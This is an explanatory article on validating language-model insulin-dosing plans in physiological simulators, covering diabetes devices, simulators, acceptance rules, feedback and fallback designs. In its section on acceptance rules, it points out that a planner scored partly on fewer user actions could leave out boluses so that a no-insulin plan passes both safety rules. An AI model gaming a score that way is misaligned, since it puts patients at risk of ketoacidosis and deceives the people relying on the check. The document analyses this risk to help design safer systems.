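# Checking language-model treatment plans in a patient simulator before they are carried out

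## Automated dosing, patient simulators and language-model planners

In simulator-checked treatment planning, a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes a medical treatment plan, such as a day of insulin doses and pump settings. Before anyone acts on the plan, a computer model of the patient predicts its effects on the body, and a program scores the predicted result. The plan can go ahead if it scores well; otherwise the language model receives the score as feedback and tries again. Researchers have tried versions of this on insulin delivery, hospital treatment records and radiotherapy planning. The work is most advanced for type 1 diabetes, where many patients already wear a sensor and a pump and mathematical models of the body go back decades.

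### Type 1 diabetes and the devices that treat it

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells of the pancreas that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. The disease affected 9.5 million people in 2025, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a review from September 2026. A healthy body mostly keeps its glucose between about 72 and 108 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), according to Khodaei, Candelino and colleagues (2019) in *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems*. A person with type 1 diabetes has to imitate that regulation with a low, steady supply of insulin around the clock (basal insulin) and larger single doses (boluses) for meals and high glucose readings.

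An automated insulin delivery system takes over part of this work. A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between the cells, typically every five minutes, and a pump infuses insulin under the skin. A control algorithm uses the sensor readings to raise or lower the basal supply, steering glucose towards a chosen level, the set point. The first such system on the market was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* describes how it recalculates the basal dose every five minutes from current and predicted sensor readings. Its set point can be 120 mg/dL, or 150 mg/dL when the user selects a temporary target.

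The user still has plenty to do, mainly because insulin acts slowly. Pumped insulin has to pass from under the skin into the blood, and then into the fluid around the muscle cells, before it has much effect. The carbohydrate in a meal usually reaches the blood sooner. An algorithm that responds only once the sensor reading rises therefore starts late, and if it compensates with a large dose, much of that dose is still acting after the meal's glucose has gone. So the user announces the meal, enters a carbohydrate estimate and takes a bolus. Current systems still rely on carbohydrate counting for the best results, although rougher estimates can give adequate control, according to *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology*, a position statement by the European and American diabetes associations (Bruttomesso, Petrie and colleagues, 2026).

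*Personalized open world plan generation for safety-critical human centered autonomous systems* (Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) describes how users usually prepare for exercise. They change the set point and eat a snack with 7 g of carbohydrate half an hour beforehand. They then watch for low glucose after aerobic exercise and high glucose after interval training. Pregnancy is a harder case because the body's response to insulin shifts over months, so settings that once worked may stop working.

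### The two dosing formulas

Two short formulas cover most of the boluses that a user takes:

meal bolus = carbohydrate / carbohydrate ratio − insulin on board

correction bolus = (glucose − set point) / sensitivity factor − insulin on board

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The sensitivity factor is the drop in glucose, in mg/dL, that one unit produces. Both are set for each person. Insulin on board is the insulin from earlier doses that is still acting, and the formulas subtract it to keep doses from accumulating.

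Suppose a person has a carbohydrate ratio of 15 g per unit, a sensitivity factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, a set point of 110 mg/dL and 1 unit of insulin on board. The dose for a lunch with 40 g of carbohydrate is 40/15 − 1, or about 1.7 units. If there is no lunch but the sensor reads 230 mg/dL, the correction dose is (230 − 110)/50 − 1, or 1.4 units.

Insulin on board is the difficult term because no sensor measures it. Simple bolus calculators assume that a dose fades linearly over a period the user sets. Banerjee, Maity and colleagues (2024) call this estimate gross and often inaccurate in *CPS-LLM*. The formulas also don't account for why the person is eating. In one worked example that Banerjee and Gupta give to their language models, a person eats 7 g of carbohydrate to prevent low glucose, with a ratio of 5 g per unit of insulin and 1 unit on board. The meal formula gives 0.4 units, but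 the correct dose is zero because the snack is meant to raise glucose and insulin would counteract it.

### Harm from too much and too little insulin

Too much insulin causes harm within hours. Blood glucose below 70 mg/dL counts as hypoglycaemia, and a severe episode can cause confusion, seizures and falls. The pump can stop infusing but cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so the remedy is sugar or glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

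Too little insulin can cause both rapid and long-term harm. With almost no insulin, the body cannot use its glucose and burns fat instead. Acids called ketones then build up in the blood, causing ketoacidosis, which can be fatal. In a pump user, this can begin within hours of an interruption in insulin delivery, because the pump supplies fast-acting insulin and leaves no long-acting reserve under the skin. A person with a milder shortage may feel fine for a long time while high glucose damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years.

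Clinicians summarise a day or a fortnight of sensor readings by time in range, the share of the period in which glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and time below range, the share under 70. Banerjee and Gupta treat a 24-hour plan as safe if time below range stays under 4%, or about 58 minutes. A one-day simulation can show low glucose directly, but it reflects the slow damage from high glucose only through a percentage such as time in range.

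### Physiological simulators

A physiological simulator is a computer model that predicts how a patient's body responds over time to a plan. The best-known simple one for glucose is the Bergman minimal model, from the late 1970s. *Control of blood glucose induced by meals for type-1 diabetics* gives it in a form with inputs for meals and insulin:

dG/dt = −p₁(G − G_b) − G·X + D(t)

dX/dt = −p₂X + p₃(I − I_b)

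dI/dt = −n(I − I_b) + u(t)

G and I are the concentrations of glucose and insulin in the blood plasma, and G_b and I_b are their baseline levels. X stands for insulin in the fluid between the cells, where it acts. D(t) is the glucose arriving from a meal, and u(t) is the insulin supplied.

A dose raises the blood insulin level I, which decays at the rate n. While I is above its baseline, it adds to X, which decays at the rate p₂. Insulin lowers glucose only through X, which is multiplied by G. Insulin therefore has almost no effect when it first enters the blood, and some effect remains after the blood level returns to normal. The p₁ term represents the tendency of glucose to return to baseline without extra insulin. The ratio p₃/p₂ measures how strongly a person responds to insulin, and it varies a good deal between people.

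Bergman (2021), in *Origins and History of the Minimal Model of Glucose Regulation*, recounts how experiments showed that the model needed a delay in insulin's action. His laboratory injected glucose into a vein, sampled blood every minute for three hours and then, with Claudio Cobelli of the University of Padova, tested models of increasing complexity against the data. No model without the delay could reproduce the curves. Later experiments measured insulin in lymph from muscle and found that glucose uptake followed the level there. Bergman and Cobelli wanted the smallest model whose parameters they could calculate from a single test on a single person, and they used measured plasma insulin as an input. The equation for I lets a modeller use the pump's insulin delivery as the input instead. Simulating a whole day of meals and boluses goes beyond the three-hour test for which they designed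 the model.

Larger simulators include what the minimal model leaves out. The most widely used is the UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* lists its four parts: a virtual patient, a sensor with measurement error, a controller, and a pump model that includes the absorption of insulin from under the skin. A virtual patient is one complete set of parameter values. The developers drew 300 at random (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) from a statistical distribution meant to describe people with type 1 diabetes. Many published experiments use a smaller set of 30, including those that run on Simglucose, an open-source Python version of the simulator.

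In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of insulin control algorithms. Papers often shorten this to "FDA-approved", which overstates it. The acceptance covers testing an algorithm on a virtual population before human trials, not checking one person's treatment plan for the next day.

The simulator has also changed over time. The 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, so in 2013 the developers changed how insulin acts at low glucose and added glucagon. Until the 2017 version, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the same meal gave the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner because insulin sensitivity did not vary over the day. The version used in an experiment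 therefore matters, most of all for a plan that spans 24 hours, though how well any version predicts a real patient is a separate question.

The Bergman model and the UVA/Padova simulator are mechanistic simulators because people wrote their equations to represent known bodily processes. A learned patient model has no such equations. It is fitted to patient records by machine learning and predicts future glucose from recent glucose, food, activity and medication. *CarbMetSim* makes the same distinction between "knowledge-driven" and "data-driven" models, and describes the data-driven kind as treating the body as a black box. Both kinds can use a patient's own data. A mechanistic simulator remains mechanistic when an engineer fits its parameters to one person's sensor trace, because the data change the values of parameters such as p₁ or n but not the form of the equations. In a learned model,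 the data also shape the relation between a dose and its effect. This difference matters in fields such as intensive care, where nobody has a trusted set of equations for the whole patient.

### The planning loop

A usage plan is a timed list of actions and device settings. In Banerjee and Gupta's sample plan for one day, the set point goes to 110 mg/dL at 6 am, the sensitivity factor to 50 and the carbohydrate ratio to 15. Breakfast at 8:30 is 20 g of carbohydrate with 1 unit of insulin. Lunch at 1 pm is 40 g and dinner at 6 pm is 30 g, both with boluses calculated from the meal formula. If the sensor reads above 180 mg/dL after breakfast or above 210 mg/dL after lunch, the user takes a correction. At 10 pm the set point drops to 90 mg/dL.

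A language model can easily write such a list, but it can also easily get it wrong. Banerjee and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, for the bolus for 45 g of carbohydrate, with a ratio of 5 g per unit and 2 units of insulin on board. The model added the insulin on board instead of subtracting it, and recommended 11 units instead of 7. (The paper gives the excess as 2 units, but it is 4 relative to the correct dose.) Later models are much better at arithmetic, but even perfect arithmetic would not show whether the whole day is safe, because that depends on how this patient's body responds to all the doses together.

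In 2024, Banerjee and colleagues first proposed checking a language model's insulin-delivery plans in a patient simulator, using a system called CPS-LLM. They claim it was the first use of language models to plan control tasks for safety-critical systems in which the same person operates the device and receives its treatment. CPS-LLM ran each plan forward in the UVA/Padova simulator and gave the user feedback if the plan proved unsafe.

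In outline, the loop has five steps, each of which leaves its designer several choices:

1. **Describe the patient.** The user states the situation in words, and the system adds recent data such as sensor readings and doses. A test prompt from Banerjee and Gupta has a user at 6 pm with glucose at 121 mg/dL who wants a piece of tiramisu that the day's plan did not include. Software may also fit the simulator to the person's data at this point.
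2. **Propose a plan.** The language model, in its role as planner, writes a usage plan for the coming hours or the coming day.
3. **Simulate it.** The physiological simulator runs the plan forward and produces a predicted course, here a glucose curve.
4. **Score it.** A program compares the curve with the acceptance rule, the stated condition that a result must meet, such as less than 4% of the day under 70 mg/dL. It also produces a quality score, a number or a piece of text that can guide a revision. Steps 3 and 4 together make up the simulator check.
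5. **Accept, revise or fall back.** A plan that meets the rule may go ahead. Otherwise the score goes back to the planner, which tries again. If no plan passes within the allowed number of attempts, the system turns to its fallback. Banerjee and Gupta allow two rounds and then shut down the device's automation, which leaves the user to manage by hand.

The check covers only the simulated patient. A plan that passes but would harm the real patient is a false acceptance, and the method's usefulness depends largely on how rare false acceptances are.

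### The plan and the pump's own controller

The pump's own control algorithm, not the planner, keeps adjusting basal insulin every few minutes, whatever plan is in force. Some of these algorithms use model predictive control, which also relies on a model of the patient. A numerical optimiser searches for the best sequence of doses over a short window ahead, the pump delivers only the first dose, and the search starts again with the next reading. Because the optimiser outputs only doses, it cannot suggest a smaller dessert or a snack before a run.

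The usage plan sets meals, boluses and set points over hours, and the controller works within them. Banerjee and colleagues describe a user of Loop, an automated system, whose set point is 90 mg/dL for most of the day. At a meal the user takes a bolus and raises the set point to 110, then returns it to 90 two hours after eating. The plan has three actions, while an algorithm working in five-minute steps makes about two dozen adjustments over the same two hours.

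The two layers affect each other, so the simulation has to include both. A higher set point makes the controller deliver less basal insulin, as does the drop in glucose after a bolus. A simulator that applied the planned boluses to a patient on a fixed basal rate would leave out those reductions and could reject a plan that the real pump would have made safe. A simulator could also approve an unsafe plan if its controller cuts insulin sooner or further than the one in the patient's pump.

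## Design choices in the propose, simulate and revise loop

### Who picks the numbers

A pump controller that uses model predictive control already uses a model of the patient to search for the best doses. Anyone who adds a language model therefore has to decide which numbers, if any, the language model should choose.

*Automated Multi-Drugs Administration During Total Intravenous Anesthesia Using Multi-Model Predictive Control* (Aubouin-Pairault, Fiacchini and Dang, 2023) applies the numerical approach to anaesthesia. It doses propofol and remifentanil together, guided by the bispectral index, a brain-wave measure of how deeply a patient is unconscious. At each step, an optimiser predicts the index over the next minute and chooses the infusion rates with the lowest penalty, which rises with the gap between the predicted index and its target and with the amount of drug. Hard limits cap propofol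 at 6.67 mg per second and remifentanil at 16.67 micrograms per second. The slowest step took 0.14 seconds. Banerjee and Gupta's language models took about a minute on average to produce a new plan, although a day of meals and insulin is a much larger problem than one minute of anaesthesia.

*LLMPC* (2025) treats a language model as a sampler of plans that only approximately minimises a cost function, and attributes weak planning to that approximation. It proposes sampling several plans, scoring each with the cost function and keeping the best. The strongest argument against letting a language model choose doses is that a designer who can write down the cost function can often give it to a numerical optimiser, which searches doses more systematically and stays within its limits by construction.

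The best argument for using a language model is that it can take account of things nobody wrote into the cost function. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *DiabAgent* that rule-based controllers work from structured inputs such as glucose readings, insulin records and carbohydrate estimates, so someone has to translate a changed dinner plan or a recovery from illness into those inputs before the controller can use it. In one of their test scenarios, a person takes insulin for a meal, cancels the meal and then exercises. A controller that receives only glucose readings can respond once glucose starts to fall, but a sentence from the user could give it much earlier warning.

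Li and colleagues let a language model operate a simulated pump, and it scored slightly higher than OpenAPS, an open-source controller. That comparison only weakly supports the free-text argument, because neither system received any report of meals or other events. Their separate runs with added context are more relevant. In the cases they tried, adding context could improve control more than adding decisions did.

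Banerjee and colleagues add that language models can draw on written sources such as doctors' notes, and that users can steer them in conversation. Banerjee and Gupta also cite speed, describing planning with a language model as a fast similarity search over stored text. This argument is much less convincing than the one about written sources, because a language model generates its answer piece by piece.

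A designer can keep the free text and leave the doses to an optimiser. In *InstructMPC* (2025), the language model turns a person's instructions into predictions that feed a model predictive controller. For diabetes, "I'm skipping dinner" would become a forecast of no carbohydrate at 6 pm. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model that occasionally adjusts a driving controller's parameters, while the controller enforces the constraints at a fixed rate. In the robotics system *STeP* (2026), the language model writes goals in a formal language and a classical motion planner works out the movements. Because the language model doesn't calculate the doses in this design, it can't introduce arithmetic errors into them, but it can still misread the patient's text. If it records a snack with 6 g of carbohydrate as 60 g, the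 optimiser will calculate a dose for 60 g.

In *DIETS* (Zeng, Ji and Zhou, 2024), a language model estimates the nutrients in a described meal, and a specialised neural network proposes eight insulin doses for the next two hours. A language model rewrites the doses only if a glucose predictor finds a risk.

Even a language model that only explains treatment choices can mislead users. In *Optimizing the Design of an Artificial Pancreas to Improve Diabetes Management*, Khanna, Francon and Miikkulainen (2024) used an evolved neural network to choose carbohydrate and insulin, with GPT-4 as a chat interface. When a user asked which carbohydrate intake would minimise glucose deviation, the interface gave 292 g. The most the patient had eaten in any hour of the data was 112 g, and the evolved network tended to recommend none. The interface's answer to a question about glucose during a day of fasting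 included a prescribed insulin dose of 14.85 units. A user could easily take either figure as advice, so any number shown to the user needs the same checks as a plan.

### From text to a plan that a pump can run

Language models normally write prose, but a simulator needs times and amounts. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems*, Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) handled this by forcing the output into a fixed data format. Their language models controlled a box's heater and fan, with a new command every minute. A validation step sent any invalid plan back for another try. A fixed format prevents many parsing errors, but it can express only the actions its designer foresaw.

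Conditional steps are harder because they can be ambiguous. The sample usage plan of Banerjee and Gupta tells the user to take a correction bolus if the sensor reads above 180 mg/dL after breakfast. This could mean one correction at most, or one at every high reading until lunch. Suppose the reading is 230, the set point 110 and the sensitivity factor 50. The first correction is 2.4 units. Five minutes later the reading has hardly changed, and the formula gives zero only because it subtracts the 2.4 units still active. If the calculator stops counting earlier insulin too soon, correcting at every high reading leads to repeated doses, which a limit of one correction would prevent.

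*Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) handles ambiguous sentences in general control tasks by preserving the ambiguity during translation. In a dosing loop, the software could then simulate every interpretation of the sentence or ask the user which one is right. Silently choosing one is risky because the user may carry out another.

The simulator also has to accept everything in the plan as input. Banerjee and Gupta list its inputs as meals, boluses, their times, the starting glucose, the duration, the sensitivity factor and the carbohydrate ratio. Their sample plan also includes two set point changes and two conditional corrections, none of which is on that list. A person or program must convert these steps into inputs the simulator accepts, and if the conversion is wrong, a safe result applies to a different plan from the one proposed.

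The pump may change a plan after it is approved. The simulated pumps of Li and colleagues check each command against dose increments, dose limits, the minimum interval between boluses and the state of the device, and they record a reason for each rejection. A blocked tube or a suspended pump can also make the delivered dose smaller than the requested one. A designer can reduce this mismatch by passing the plan through a copy of the pump's interface before simulating it, so that the simulator receives the rounded and limited doses. For blockages, late meals and second helpings, the software can only compare the delivery log and the user's reports with the plan, and restart the loop when they differ.

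### Arithmetic and dose limits

Some errors can be caught without a simulator. In the 11-unit bolus described earlier, for example, the language model added the 2 units of insulin on board instead of subtracting them. The correct dose was 7 units. For someone whose sensitivity factor is 25 mg/dL per unit, the extra 4 units would lower glucose by a further 100 mg/dL.

The model made this mistake after receiving six worked examples, none of which added the insulin on board. It isn't clear which model it was. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the answer to Llama 2 7B, but Banerjee and Gupta print nearly the same text a year later under the heading "GPT o4 mini". The example therefore illustrates a type of error but doesn't show how often current models make it.

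A simple upper limit would probably miss it. Banerjee and Gupta used five criteria to flag absurd answers in their evaluation:

- two meals within 15 minutes
- a meal of more than 300 g of carbohydrate
- consecutive boluses of more than 20 units within 15 minutes
- a set point below 20 mg/dL
- a wrongly calculated correction bolus

The 11-unit answer passes all five, since it is under 20 units and is a meal bolus. The limit on the set point is also so loose that 25 mg/dL would pass, although glucose at that level is an emergency.

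Recalculating the dose from the formula catches the error immediately, and the software can report the specific error to the planner. A simulator might also catch it, but only as low glucose some hours after the meal, and only if the simulated patient is sensitive enough to insulin. It is better still for the planner to refer to the formula instead of doing the arithmetic, as the sample plan does at lunch and dinner, and let ordinary code calculate the dose.

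The formula doesn't apply to snacks eaten to prevent low glucose, so the plan also needs a field for the purpose of each meal. Banerjee and colleagues show why a correct dose is weak evidence of correct reasoning. For a 7 g snack with 3 units of insulin on board, their language model again added the insulin on board, gave the total as 1.4 units when its own sum came to 4.4, and then suggested that the user might take no insulin. That suggestion was correct, so a check on the dose alone would miss the errors.

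Fixed limits can also depend on the patient's current state. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) describes LLM-T1D, which has a deterministic override layer between the language model and the pump. The layer estimates insulin on board and cuts any bolus that would exceed the patient's maximum. If glucose is near or below 100 mg/dL and falling faster than 2 mg/dL per minute, it blocks every bolus. A separate detector checks for contradictions between the dose and the explanation, such as a large bolus alongside the words "glucose is falling rapidly".

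These rules are simple enough to inspect, but whether they would stop the 11-unit error depends on the cap. With a cap of 15 units on board, the dose goes through unchanged. With a cap of 10, the layer cuts it to 8, which is still one unit too many. If the layer clips a dose after the simulator check, the pump delivers a plan that nobody simulated.

The evidence for LLM-T1D is weak. Sarkar, the sole author, tested only 20 virtual patients and reports no test of the override layer on its own. A note under the main results describes them as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics". Even in these results, virtual adults reached extreme glucose levels more often with LLM-T1D than with conventional dosing (1.60% against 0.35%), although only conventional dosing received meal announcements.

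### The simulated patient, the horizon and the number of runs

Banerjee and Gupta fit the UVA/Padova simulator to a patient by recovering three coefficients from that person's data with an algorithm called SINDY-MPC. When they replayed real patients' data, the typical error was about 11 to 13 mg/dL. This measures how well the model fits past days, but checking a treatment plan requires the harder task of predicting the effects of doses and meals the patient hasn't yet tried.

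The software fits three coefficients that describe how insulin spreads, builds up and clears. It does not fit insulin sensitivity, and an error in that parameter changes the predicted effect of every bolus.

The time of day the data come from can also matter. In the earlier system of Banerjee and colleagues, a neural network recovered two of the coefficients almost exactly from simulated data. Its estimate of the third was 4.0 from overnight data and 3.6 from evening data, against a true value of 2.8. The overnight estimate was 43% too high, even though the data came from the same equations that the network was fitting. Data from a real patient would also reflect processes that the equations omit.

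The horizon, the length of time that the simulation covers, has to extend well beyond the last action. Khanna and colleagues scored their plans on the next hour only, which is too short for a lack of food to cause a large drop in blood glucose. The optimiser therefore settled on no carbohydrate and a high basal rate, a plan that scored well over the hour but would be a poor way to treat a person for a day.

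In Zeng and colleagues' two-hour window, the doses are 15 minutes apart, so the simulation covers only about 15 minutes of the last dose's effect. Insulin keeps working for hours, and they note that fat can delay the glucose peak until three to five hours after a meal. A 24-hour simulation avoids most of this problem, provided that the plan's last bolus comes several hours before the end. But over a longer simulation, prediction errors accumulate and the user is more likely to depart from the plan. Model predictive control can use a short horizon because it carries out only the first step before planning again, whereas a usage plan commits the user for much longer.

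The remaining choice is how many versions of the patient and the day to simulate. Banerjee and Gupta describe one fitted patient per plan. Relying on a single model can make the worst case worse even when the average result barely changes. In anaesthesia, Aubouin-Pairault and colleagues tested one controller that assumed an average patient and another that ran 45 patient models in parallel and used the best match. Over 500 virtual patients, the lowest bispectral index during induction averaged about 48 with both controllers, inside the target range of 45 to 55. In the worst case, it fell to 34 with the average model and to 38 with the 45 models.

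A planning loop could use the same set of models more cautiously by accepting a plan only if it passes for every model that fits the patient's recent data. It should also test changes to the day in separate runs, such as a smaller lunch, a late meal, a missed bolus or an unplanned walk. With the sample plan's carbohydrate ratio of 15 and sensitivity factor of 50, a lunch that contains 25 g of carbohydrate instead of the expected 40 g leaves the user with one unit too much insulin, enough to lower glucose by 50 mg/dL. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the anaesthesia controller updated all 45 models and solved its optimisation within 0.14 seconds. However, a plan that passes every variation becomes harder to find as the designer adds more of them.

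### The acceptance rule

Papers on simulator checks often state the acceptance rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on a signal over time. Its conditions can be true or false, but they also have a robustness, a signed number for the margin. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026) gives the standard definition, under which the robustness of an "always" condition is its lowest value over the period. For "glucose is always above 70 mg/dL", it is

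robustness = minimum over the day of (glucose − 70)

If the lowest simulated reading is 82, the robustness is +12 and the plan passes. If it is 58, the robustness is −12 and the plan fails.

Banerjee and Gupta write their safety condition in this form, but the rule they apply is that time below range must stay under 4%. A day can pass one rule and fail the other. A day has 288 five-minute readings, and 4% of 288 is 11.52, so up to 11 readings, or 55 minutes, can be below 70 mg/dL, however low they are. The table applies both rules to four invented days.

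| Simulated day | Robustness of "always above 70" | Time below range | Always above 70? | Under 4%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading at 69, the rest in range | −1 | 0.3% | Fail | Pass |
| 11 readings at 45, the rest in range | −25 | 3.8% | Fail | Pass |
| 12 readings at 69, the rest in range | −1 | 4.2% | Fail | Fail |
| No insulin, glucose never below 140 | +70 | 0% | Pass | Pass |

The percentage rule allows 55 minutes at 45 mg/dL, which is dangerous, but rejects an hour at 69. Robustness depends only on the lowest reading, so one brief dip to 65 counts the same as six hours there. A designer can combine the rules, for example by allowing less than 4% of the day under 70 and no reading under 54, a level clinicians treat as more serious.

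The last row shows a flaw in both rules. Neither has an upper limit, so a plan with no insulin passes both, even though it could lead to ketoacidosis. The risk is greater in Banerjee and Gupta's loop because the planner also receives the number of user actions, where fewer is better, so leaving out boluses improves both scores. Their accepted plans kept time in range at about 81%, so the planner didn't improve its scores this way in their tests, but the rule doesn't prevent it.

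Zeng and colleagues accept a plan only if every predicted glucose value lies between 70 and 180 mg/dL. In temporal logic, the robustness of two conditions joined by "and" is the smaller of their margins, here glucose − 70 and 180 − glucose. A value 5 mg/dL too low therefore scores the same as one 5 mg/dL too high, though the low is usually more urgent. The upper limit would also reject many ordinary days, because a meal can push glucose above 180 for a while without great harm.

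A weighted score avoids such abrupt cut-offs, but it permits trade-offs. Li and colleagues evaluate their system with a score out of 100 that weights time in range at 50%, low glucose at 35% and variability at 15%. Spending 4% of the time below 70 lowers the score by about 9 points, which a plan can offset with 19 percentage points more time in range. That may be reasonable for comparing two controllers over many days, but as an acceptance rule it would let good glucose control in the afternoons offset a dangerous night.

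Any of these rules also needs a safety margin for the simulator's own error. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) explains that robustness measures how much added error a signal can take before the verdict changes. The glucose predictor of Zeng and colleagues has an average error of 16 to 20 mg/dL. If the lowest predicted value is 75 mg/dL and the limit is 70, the plan passes by 5 mg/dL, well within that error.

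With a margin of 20, no predicted value could fall below 90. The sample plan's overnight set point is also 90, so even a perfect controller would leave no room for a dip, and the plan would fail with any larger margin. A designer can raise the set point and accept higher glucose, improve the simulator, or tolerate more false acceptances.

A plan also needs a margin for timing. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) distinguishes robustness in a signal's value from robustness to events happening early or late. A plan with a comfortable glucose margin may still be unsafe if dinner arrives 40 minutes after the insulin bolus.

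### What goes back to the planner

If the software returns only "rejected" when a plan fails, the planner has no feedback on what to change and may revise the wrong part. For example, a plan might fail because too large a lunch bolus makes glucose drop to 58 mg/dL at 3:40 pm and stay below 70 for 85 minutes. The planner might respond by cutting the breakfast bolus, which would raise glucose all morning and do little to correct the afternoon low.

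A score contains more information. Banerjee and Gupta send the planner the time below range, which would be 5.9% here, and the number of actions the plan requires of the user. A person types both into the chat, so the published loop isn't fully automatic. The percentage shows whether a revision has helped, but not which meal caused the problem.

The full trace includes the timing, but it takes 288 numbers to cover a day. Zeng and colleagues send the language model two hours of predicted glucose values, along with recent food and the planned doses, and tell it that high glucose may need more insulin and low glucose less. Language models can have difficulty using long rows of numbers, so Sarkar adds labels such as "rising rapidly" to the readings. When Banerjee and colleagues asked an untuned Llama 2 7B for a series of insulin-on-board values, it returned nonsense, though this is weak evidence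 about current models.

A short description of the failure may be the best compromise, such as "lowest value 58 at 3:40 pm, below 70 for 85 minutes". With an "always" rule this takes no extra work, because the software already has to find the lowest point to calculate the robustness. To find the cause, the software has to look further back, since the responsible dose may have come two or three hours earlier. It could remove or reduce one dose at a time, rerun the simulation and report which change prevents the low. Banerjee and Gupta tested their loop with and without the safety score but didn't compare formats, so this suggestion is based on reasoning rather than test results.

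Each message should also repeat the patient's settings and limits, because Banerjee and Gupta found that all their language models lost track of earlier context and needed reminders from the user. Without this repetition, a revision might fix the afternoon part of the plan but bring back a meal the user had already ruled out.

The planner could also request simulations itself. Østensen and colleagues gave two of their language models a forward simulator, which the models could call to test actions over the next ten minutes. This gives the planner useful feedback while it drafts, but it can't replace the final simulator check, because the model might not call the simulator. The surrounding software has to run the final check on every plan.

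### Attempts, fallback and replanning

A loop needs a way to stop. *When control meets large language models* (2026) outlines automated controller design with an explicit exit for when no design succeeds. Banerjee and Gupta acknowledge that their two-round limit can trigger the fallback when a third round might have found a good plan. But a higher limit is less safe, since more attempts create more chances for simulator error to let an unsafe plan pass.

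Zeng and colleagues describe a loop that continues until the predictor finds no remaining risk, and they state no limit on the number of rounds. Under their acceptance rule, the loop might never end. If a user starts at 210 mg/dL, the first predicted values will exceed 180 whatever the dose, because insulin needs time to work. The instructions suggest more insulin for high glucose, so each round could increase the dose. The resulting low glucose might fall outside the two-hour window, where the predictor can't detect it. Capping the number of rounds would limit these dose increases, and an acceptance rule that allows time for high glucose to fall would remove their cause.

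What the system does when it finds no safe plan deserves as much thought as the plan itself. Banerjee and Gupta shut down the device's automation, which is a drastic response to a failed search. Failing to find a safe way to fit in a piece of tiramisu doesn't mean the pump's controller has become unsafe, and shutting it down removes the automatic reduction in basal insulin that protects a sleeping user. The simplest alternative is to keep the controller running, reject the new plan and tell the user that the software has found no safe dose for the cake.

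The software can also return to the last accepted plan if that plan's assumptions still hold. Sarkar's system falls back on a preset, low-risk basal rate and alerts a person. Even a modest basal rate can be too much when a large bolus is still active, so the software should simulate the fallback from the patient's current state too. It must have a fallback that works before it starts searching for a better plan.

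The loop also needs a rule for when to plan again. Fixed intervals are easy to test, but they can miss an unexpected meal or waste computation on a quiet night. The language model of Li and colleagues can set its own next review time and choose events that trigger an earlier one, such as a reported meal or a device alarm. It is safer to cap the waiting time and make some triggers compulsory, because a planner that is wrong about the situation may also set the next review too late.

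When a plan is revised in the middle of a day, ordinary robustness still covers the whole day. If glucose fell to 62 mg/dL at 9 am, the day's robustness can't rise above −8, so the score no longer distinguishes good afternoon plans from mediocre ones. *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in robotics with a "robustness-to-go" that isolates the contribution of the rest of the period.

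The limit on time below range covers the whole day, so low readings from before a replan count toward it. If 8 of the 11 permitted low readings occurred in the morning, 3 are left for the rest of the day. If each replan started a new 24-hour period, all 11 would be permitted again, and a user who replanned several times could have far more low readings than the rule was meant to allow. The software can prevent this by carrying the morning's total forward.

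A planner that takes a minute to respond is fast enough to advise on dessert, but too slow when glucose is already falling steeply. Li and colleagues report promising case studies in which a rule-based controller regulates glucose in the background and the language model makes less frequent decisions. The pump can then reduce insulin immediately, while the planner is still generating advice on what the user should eat.

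## What a passed simulation proves

A plan that passes the simulator check has met the acceptance rule for one simulated patient on one simulated day. The strength of this evidence about the real patient depends on how accurate the simulator is, how many plans the planner tried before one passed, and whether the planner used the scores to revise its plans.

### Proposing and checking

The theoretical case for the loop comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions to reach a goal. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, 2024) argue that language models are good sources of candidate plans but can't guarantee that any of them works, so separate software should check them. In their LLM-Modulo framework, several critics examine each candidate. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each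 action is possible at that point in the plan. Soft critics judge style or preference, and may be language models. A plan goes ahead only if every hard critic accepts it. Otherwise the software combines the criticisms into a new prompt for the language model.

A checker is sound if it never accepts an incorrect plan. A planning system is complete if it finds a correct plan whenever one exists. In LLM-Modulo, soundness comes entirely from the hard critics, while completeness depends on whether the language model ever proposes a correct plan. A weak language model makes the system fail more often, but the plans it accepts are still correct. In Blocksworld, a toy problem about stacking blocks, the success rate reached 82% within 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, a standard plan validator. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, the rate reached only about 10%, but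 the plans that VAL accepted were still correct. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study by the same group, found that a language model's plans could also give a conventional planner a useful starting point.

A language model might instead check its own plans. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, using GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four tasks. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. The other two tasks were Blocksworld and its disguised version. The table gives the share of problems solved.

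| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker, pass or fail only | Sound checker, names first error | Sound checker, up to 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
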